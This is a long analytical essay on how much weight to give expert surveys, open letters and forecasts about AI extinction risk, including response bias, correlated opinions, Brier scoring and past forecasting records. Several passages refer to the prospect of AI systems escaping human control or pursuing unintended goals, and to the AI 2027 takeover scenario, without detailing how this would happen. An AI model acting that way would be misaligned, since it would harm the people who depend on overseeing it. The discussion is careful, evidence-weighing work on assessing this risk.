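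The extinction answers vary less, but they have a similar flaw. In 2023 the median was 5% for the main question and 10% for the version about extinction caused by losing control of AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the median for that version should have been lower. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

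The format of the answer may matter even more. AI Impacts mentions a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) in which respondents saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, nobody else has found this effect, and that someone who really meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a reasonable argument that respondents understood what 5% means, but weaker evidence that they had a stable opinion before Grace asked.

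People who cite the survey results often leave out part of the question. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. AI Impacts acknowledges that it does not know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low.

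### Who answered and who did not

A 10% response rate leaves plenty of room for bias. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) made the natural objection that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey at all. How much this matters depends on how large the difference in willingness was. Let *s* be the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and suppose that such people were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else. The share *p* among all the researchers invited would then be

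$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1 - s)}$$

If 51% of the researchers who answered a survey were worried, the share among all those invited would be about 34% if worried researchers were twice as likely as others to respond, and about 17% if they were five times as likely.

Grace has some evidence that the bias is much smaller than that. In 2023 about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so the extinction questions did not drive many people away. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Most importantly, people who had thought about the subject only a little or very little gave the same median estimate as the whole group, 5%. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey out of concern about extinction.

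That is a good answer to the charge that worried people skewed the sample. But it also means that some of the strongest evidence for the survey's fairness comes from people who said they had hardly thought about the question. Their answers are good evidence of what ordinary AI researchers believe, but weak expert evidence about the danger itself.

Other biases skew survey results in different directions. AI Impacts found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to take part, and those who did were more worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. According to Portfolio, people at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds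 researchers to survey.

In the 2024 data, 51% of 1,489 respondents, or about 760 published AI researchers, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparable. That count does not depend on the response rate. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the danger was zero, the claim that only a few cranks outside the field take it seriously would still be false.

### The critics' case

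Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the survey's 2023 edition. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, an assumption not every researcher accepts. The second complaint is true of the question about the long-run effect of such machines, but not of the main extinction question, which asks about future AI advances in general. The median was 5% for both questions.

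Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that this drew attention away from more urgent problems. The version of the question about losing control does name a cause, though a vague one, and the answers to it were higher. Van Erven's complaint is still fair in one respect, because two people who both answer 5% may be imagining quite different events, and averaging their answers doesn't show who has the better reasons.

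Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She ignored her own invitation, as she does most requests for work from strangers. She suspected that more junior people were more likely to respond because they get less email.

Grace answers that the survey gives at least one measure of how many researchers are concerned, and that she has written up the case against expecting AI to cause extinction. Some critics suspected that money from funders linked to effective altruism had influenced the questions. Grace says that such money was easy to find, so there was little incentive to please anyone. She also says that much of the money she raised for the survey went to respondents to reduce bias.

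Dietterich's other objection is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and nobody asks them to justify their numbers. Grace largely agrees. She calls the answers rough guesses and thinks they are useful mainly because people used to assume that nobody who worked in AI was worried. The surveys refute that assumption, but they give much less support for treating 10% as a measurement of the danger.

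### Surveys that asked about something else

Surveys that appear to contradict AI Impacts' results have often used a different question. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers, about 50% more than the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts, which considers its own methods better. Portfolio cites what appears to be the same survey as finding that only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. A person can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century and still worry more about misinformation this year.

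Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' own survey, too, 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Most respondents (72%) wanted more research on AI safety, but they disagreed about the pace of AI development, with 34% favouring faster development than at present, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace. A politician who cites the 10% median in support of a slowdown is therefore drawing a conclusion that many of the respondents would reject.

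In March 2025 an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Sceptics often cite this figure, but it covers only one route to capability, the first link in the chain, and a researcher might expect another method to succeed. Opinions may have changed since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, but 22% thought it already existed. The sample is small and the questions were different, so the two surveys can't establish a trend.

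The Cybernews survey also shows how much it matters whether people are asked if something is plausible or how probable it is. About 64% of respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. But only 9.7% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative, and almost half expected it to be good.

The definition of a catastrophe can have a similar effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a late 2025 study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within about five years if nothing changed. The examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of over $100 billion, a threshold that environmental damage or unemployment could reach without threatening anyone's survival. The result is therefore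 less alarming than it first seems when compared with the AI Impacts surveys.

Averages also exclude people who refuse to guess. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports three kinds of answer. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, while others called it low and the evidence very weak. A third group said that nobody knows enough to give an estimate, which may be the most defensible answer.

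### What a signature shows

Survey respondents answer privately, and researchers can at least count the people who did not reply. Organisers of an open letter publish only the names of those who agreed to sign. A signature shows that a person was willing to be publicly associated with the letter, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is. The list also does not show how many people refused to sign or never heard of the letter.

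The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, approached the first hundred signatories and interviewed those who were willing. They published the results in *Why They're Worried* (2023), after the interviewees had approved how the paper represented them. Relatively few interviewees thought AI was about to threaten humanity's survival. Many did not expect the pause to happen, or doubted it would achieve much. Some were mainly concerned about how fast companies were competing, and signed to start a public discussion. The interviewees may not be typical of the other signatories, but their answers show that people can sign a text without believing all of it.

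Organisers can reduce this problem by keeping statements short. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) is a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". The center kept it short because it thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Signatories very probably agreed with the sentence, but it contains no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both honestly sign it.

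In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. The three who did not sign may still hold the same view of the risk, since a person can consistently regard reducing the risk of extinction as a global priority and oppose a ban.

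The 2025 list also included Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Their signatures would be poor evidence for a technical claim, but the statement is mostly a demand about what governments should allow. On that question, a signature also counts as political support, which doesn't require expertise. It would be a mistake to cite the total number of signatures, which passed 100,000 within days, as the number of experts who think superintelligence is dangerous.

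### How many independent opinions

Even a complete list of everyone's sincere beliefs would not settle how much weight to give them. Goldman argues that a second expert who merely follows the first adds nothing, and a standard result from statistics can extend this point to large groups.

Suppose *n* people each estimate the same quantity, and each estimate equals the truth plus some error. If the errors are independent and equally large on average, with variance σ², they partly cancel out, and the variance of the group's average is σ²/*n*. If the errors of any two people have a correlation *r*, the variance is instead

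$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)r]}{n}$$

An average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions to which the group is equivalent:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If the correlation between people's opinions is only 0.1, 1,000 people count as about 10 independent opinions. The first 100 count as about 9, so the other 900 add less than one. The total never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, however long the list gets.

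*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models estimated the risk at about 10%, but their answers can hardly count as 241 independent judgements, because developers train them on much of the same text, including news reports about what AI researchers think.

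People are more independent than that, but nobody has measured *r* for either side of the AI dispute. Among those who warn, shared books, forums, career programmes and funders could make the same errors more common. Prominent people also influence one another. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted a series of other insiders to speak out. They may have reached their views separately and chosen to speak out in the same week, but a listener who hears nine warnings in two days cannot tell. The way interviewees are recruited can add to the problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on the nonprofit Palisade Research's video interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. Palisade acknowledges that it found them through its own contacts and that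 they are not representative.

Sceptics also have influences in common. Many older AI researchers remember decades of grand promises that came to nothing, and may all discount the latest one for that reason. People who spend their days fixing a model's silly mistakes may find it hard to imagine a dangerous model. Investors back the same companies and listen to one another. Critics who study AI's present harms attend the same conferences and cite the same papers. If most academics regarded worry about extinction as very fringe until recently, as Krueger says, then some who were worried probably kept quiet to protect their reputations, and so appeared to agree with the sceptics.

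The AI Impacts respondents' errors are probably less correlated than those of people who sign a letter, because respondents answer privately and AI Impacts does not recruit them through one another. But they follow the same news. Their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved about 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That shift was justified if ChatGPT was good evidence of rapid progress, but if it was misleading, the respondents shared an error that increasing the sample from 738 to 2,778 would not have corrected.

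Agreement between separate communities is stronger evidence than agreement among the same number of people in one community. Two groups of 500, each with an internal correlation of 0.1 but with no errors in common, are equivalent to about 20 independent opinions. A single group of 1,000 with the same internal correlation is equivalent to about 10.

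## How past forecasts about AI turned out

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best guide an outsider has. People have made many predictions about AI since the 1950s, but much of that record is hard to score. The prediction "AI will transform medicine" can hardly fail, because it has no deadline and nobody has specified what would count as transforming it. To be scored, a forecast needs a definite outcome, a date and preferably a probability.

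### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the probability the forecaster gave, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores on each question.

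The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, provides an example. In 2022 a nonprofit that studies prediction asked AI experts and superforecasters when an AI system would win a gold medal there. (Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions.) AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to that outcome: 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Their scores are therefore

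$$(0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.95 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0.086 - 1)^2 \approx 0.84$$

Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50%. But a single bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad. Forecasters are perfectly calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, so events they give a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times. If this event was the one in 43, the average score over all 43 questions would be an excellent 0.02.

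The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the score that person should expect is

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster states, so the best policy is to state *q*. That incentive works only if someone will eventually check the answer.

### Dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of the older forecasts. Stuart Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both of which warned about AI. Colleagues had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the prediction gave a range.

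The predictions varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Forecasters most often predicted that the technology would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that AI researchers expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

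The most quoted finding, that experts did no better than anyone else, came from a mistaken comparison. About 34% of the 62 predictions counted as expert were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 39% of the 33 counted as non-expert, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result, some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

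Armstrong also sorted the predictions by the type of person who made them. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were for more than 75 years. Among other AI researchers, the shares were 27% and 23%. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but they suggest that people who choose to work on general AI expect it sooner. They may understand the subject better, or they may have chosen it because they were already optimistic.

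The error does not affect the reasons Armstrong and Sotala gave for expecting poor predictions. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats itself, when it breaks down into smaller parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasting the arrival of a machine that nobody has built has almost none of these features. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, meaning a large amount of known work, from insight. People can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will have the insight needed to prove a famous conjecture. People who predicted that AI would arrive once computers were fast enough assumed that only grind remained, often without arguing for that assumption.

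We also can't use the failed predictions in such a database to judge whether people are generally too optimistic about the pace of AI, because every date that has failed so far was bound to be too early. A prediction of human-level AI for 1990 was wrong by 1991, but a prediction for 2100 can't prove too late until human-level AI arrives.

### Failed hopes, alarms and doubts

Predictions about narrower abilities can overestimate or underestimate progress. The failed predictions below come from well-known participants in public arguments about AI, or from people who attached a probability or a stake to their claim. Each person named a specific outcome, and either the deadline has passed or a machine has since done what the person doubted. Because the examples were chosen for being wrong, they show what kinds of mistakes people make but not how often each side makes them.

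In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 machines could do very little of that work.

Yudkowsky argued until at least 1999 that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would by default cause human extinction, as the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel recounted in 2022. Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time and has since disowned much of what he wrote then. The failed forecast is still relevant to how much weight his confidence deserves, because his argument for it resembled his later one about AI.

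Hinton made his best-known mistaken forecast at a conference in Toronto in November 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious that within five years" deep learning would do better than they did. He added that it might take ten. Almost ten years later, hospitals are still hiring radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software did become good at many of the image-reading tasks he had in mind. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order, and take legal responsibility for the result. Hinton knew a great deal about neural networks and much less about hospitals, so this was a case of trespassing in Ballantyne's sense.

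More recent optimistic forecasts have failed too. *2025 in AI predictions* collects and grades forecasts about that year. Elon Musk had said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" by then. The grader judged this mostly false, but acknowledged that the uneven abilities of current systems make it hard to assess. Aidan McLau, an AI developer, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward. None did in 2025, so his Brier score was 0.36. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of the year his own project would produce a system that could prove theorems as well as he could. He was also wrong, but his claim and McLau's were easier to score than Musk's.

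Doubters have made the opposite mistake. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you push a table, an object resting on it will move too, and that no text explains this. He gave this as an example of something a system trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", was "never gonna learn about". The example failed ten months later, when ChatGPT came out and could answer questions of that kind. LeCun can reply that writing a correct sentence about a table is not the same as understanding physics, and his broader view that language models are a dead end does not depend on the example.

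In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would reliably get As on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one that March. One A was not enough to decide the bet, but Caplan had clearly expected the first to take much longer.

Sceptics have also been right. In 1965, the year of Simon's forecast, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers were mistaking early successes for steady progress towards general intelligence. His view matched the next two decades better than Simon's forecast did, although he lost to a chess program in 1967. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his criticism as one of its five case studies. In December 2022, before GPT-4 was released, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus correctly predicted that it would still often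 produce fluent falsehoods.

### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published the main results in a peer-reviewed journal as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

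For questions beyond 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for accurately guessing the other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring, because nobody can pay a forecaster in 2100 for being right about extinction. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. Hadshar, in an account written with the Institute, gives the median estimates for AI. In these estimates, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

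| By | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Different expectations about when AGI would arrive explain only part of this gap. When the organisers told participants in a follow-up questionnaire to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose from about 0.2% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Most of the gap remained, so the two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen once AGI existed. They disagreed much less about priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the threats, both groups gave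 the largest share to AI.

Sceptics can fairly cite the low figures, since the superforecasters had no obvious stake and had been right about other things. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, a test called reciprocal scoring, were also less worried. However, the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that this may simply reflect how much time superforecasters have spent discussing forecasts with one another.

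There are also doubts about the experts, only about 30 of whom specialized in AI. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the original report as saying that about 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another reader points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most and whom Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he met in the tournament. He also found that many superforecasters took recent progress in AI for the usual hype and would not look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

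Participants' estimates changed very little over four months of argument, although they could earn money by persuading one another. When the Institute recontacted some of them in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their estimates. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing the evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Their evidence is that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long term.

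That explanation is plausible, but the pattern of forecasts doesn't establish it. Someone may reasonably expect a few ordinary years followed by a dangerous change. Similarly, two people could agree that a bridge will stand this winter but disagree about its later safety because only one has seen rust in the cables. Neither side persuaded the other, either, so if the participants were seeking confirmation, the unworried ones were probably doing it too.

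The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of sceptical and concerned forecasters, and looked for events that would bring their estimates closer together. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the two sides' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and that one of the best short-term tests was expected to narrow that gap by only about one point. They were much closer on whether AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%.

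### Whose short-range forecasts were better

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare participants' accuracy with their views on risk. It found that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, and that superforecasters and experts scored almost the same overall. These results favour neither side, but with only 38 questions, many about events that were always unlikely, the institute could easily have missed a modest relationship between accuracy and worry. Short-range accuracy also may not carry over to claims about 2100.

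The questions about AI look different. Both groups gave low probabilities to what actually happened, and the superforecasters' were lower.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
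| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts gave these four outcomes a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters gave them about 10%. This favors the experts, who were also the more worried group. But all four questions were about one technology, and the faster-than-expected improvement of larger language models could alone explain all four results. In green technology, the experts had higher expectations than the superforecasters and were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost about $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, and in AI that expectation happened to be right.

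Individual participants did even worse against simple rules, failing to beat either one that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the existing trend. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

If people are still here in 2100, that will be only weak evidence about who was right on extinction, as Astral Codex Ten also argues. Survival is about 1.03 times as likely if the risk is 0.38% as it is if the risk is 3%, so the forecasters who gave the lower estimate will have made only a slightly better prediction.

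### The record since 2025

A larger and more worried group made forecasts about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results for 421 people, most of whom found the questionnaire through a newsletter about AI or social media. Three-quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

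| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software problems | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
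| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters expected some developments too soon and others too late. Their forecasts were close on two tests of AI ability, a little high on one and too low on two. They underestimated AI revenue by almost half and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

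The forecasters did less well when asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models in several areas. It raised the ratings for hacking (to which the median forecast had given a 60% chance), acting autonomously (65%), and helping people make biological or similar weapons (30%). The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The largest mistake was underestimating how much a model could help would-be weapon makers. However, OpenAI decides these ratings itself, so the questions were partly about how the company would behave.

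*AI 2027* (April 2025) is a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. Sceptics often treat it as a prediction. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given its detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be useful even if it is unlikely. But the story's timing was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing, so it is fair to check the dates.

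*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecast, concludes that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. The group had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, but the best score was 74.5%. It had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the group's forecast, and the group judged most of its descriptions of the technology to be on pace. At 65% of the original speed, AI would begin to take over AI research in late 2027 and produce superintelligence by mid-2029. The group thinks growth in computing power will slow, so it moves these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

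Authors who grade their own work have some freedom over what to count. Here the authors averaged over categories because almost half of the individual predictions concerned computing power. This gave a less favorable result than the 75% they would have reported by averaging over individual predictions. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published with the story. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was on pace with their corrected model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph.

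In 2021, before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024. The yearly figures add up to 19 fully correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong. He was fully right on 7 of the 9 predictions for 2022 and 7 of the 16 for 2024, so his accuracy fell as he looked further ahead. That is a good record for such specific claims, though he gave no probabilities and another grader might be stricter.

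The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected AGI later than the experts did. The people and definitions have changed since, so the reversal does not prove that superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts did, but it makes it harder to cite them as the group that expects AI to develop slowly.

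It is too early to score the panel's long-range forecasts, but some of the short-range ones already look low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute judges from recent test results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The Institute has also had to correct how it reported one set of answers. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of 2030. After it published *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected that an expected share of votes is not the probability of a scenario, and the Institute changed its wording.

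In 2020, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, expected the first general AI system in about 50 years. By July 2026 their median was October 2032. Most of that change happened by 2023, and the date has since stayed in the early 2030s. According to Astral Codex Ten, their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe also rose from 6% to 15% in roughly a year from the summer of 2022. A calibrated forecaster should expect future revisions to cancel out on average, because any predictable change should already be in the forecast. A large shift in one direction therefore suggests that the earlier users were too slow to expect progress or that the later ones overreacted to ChatGPT, but nobody can tell which until the predicted date arrives or passes.

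### Whether the errors run one way

The errors differ with the kind of claim. Since 2022, forecasts of how AI systems would do on tests of their abilities have more often been too low than too high, and people with a good general forecasting record have made some of the lowest. Sceptics who named a specific thing that language models would never do have also fared badly, because they too expected too little. This gives some support to the complaint by people worried about AI risk that others keep underestimating the technology.

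Dramatic predictions of when machines will match or surpass people at everything have so far been too early. Simon and Musk made that mistake almost sixty years apart, and *AI 2027* seems to have made a milder version of it. Hinton was too early about a single profession. An AI system can pass a test long before an organisation rearranges its work around it, so a forecaster can correctly predict test results and still be wrong about jobs. Revenue is an exception, since even very optimistic people expected AI companies to earn much less in 2025 than they did.

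So a listener has reason to distrust both "AI will never do this" and "AI will do everything by next year", and to ask anyone who makes either claim for a trend line. Nearly all the forecasts scored so far concern AI's capabilities rather than its danger, but superforecasters and experts disagreed most about what would happen after highly capable systems existed. Hardly any resolved questions have tested whether such systems would pursue goals that nobody intended, or whether people would fail to stop them.

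## What to demand of claims about unprecedented technology

Nobody has a track record of predicting whether advanced AI would pursue unintended goals or escape control, so people who speak about these things rely on judgement. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out when such judgement deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuition goes wrong. They report that they expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

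"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise," a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for certain cues to reliably precede certain outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a stock's price already reflects any useful public information. Long-range political forecasters fail it too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts over many years and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

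Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet neither condition, and neither do confident forecasts of safety. Nobody has watched a series of systems more capable than people, some of which escaped control, so nobody has been able to learn which signs distinguish those from the rest. The feedback that does exist can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. With AI, each year without a disaster seems to confirm the optimists' view, but if dangerous systems do not exist yet, the year would have been uneventful even if the optimists were wrong.

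How sure someone sounds is a poor guide to whether they are right. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. Experts also tend to be skilled at some of their tasks and not others. A machine-learning engineer soon learns whether a change has improved a model, and may develop real intuition about such changes, but gets no such feedback on predictions about 2050.

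These conditions apply to intuition, not to explicit calculation. Where cues are weak, simple formulas often do better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63 of the studies, about as accurate in 65, and less accurate in 8. But building a reliable formula requires a set of similar cases, and AI catastrophe has no such cases.

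### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

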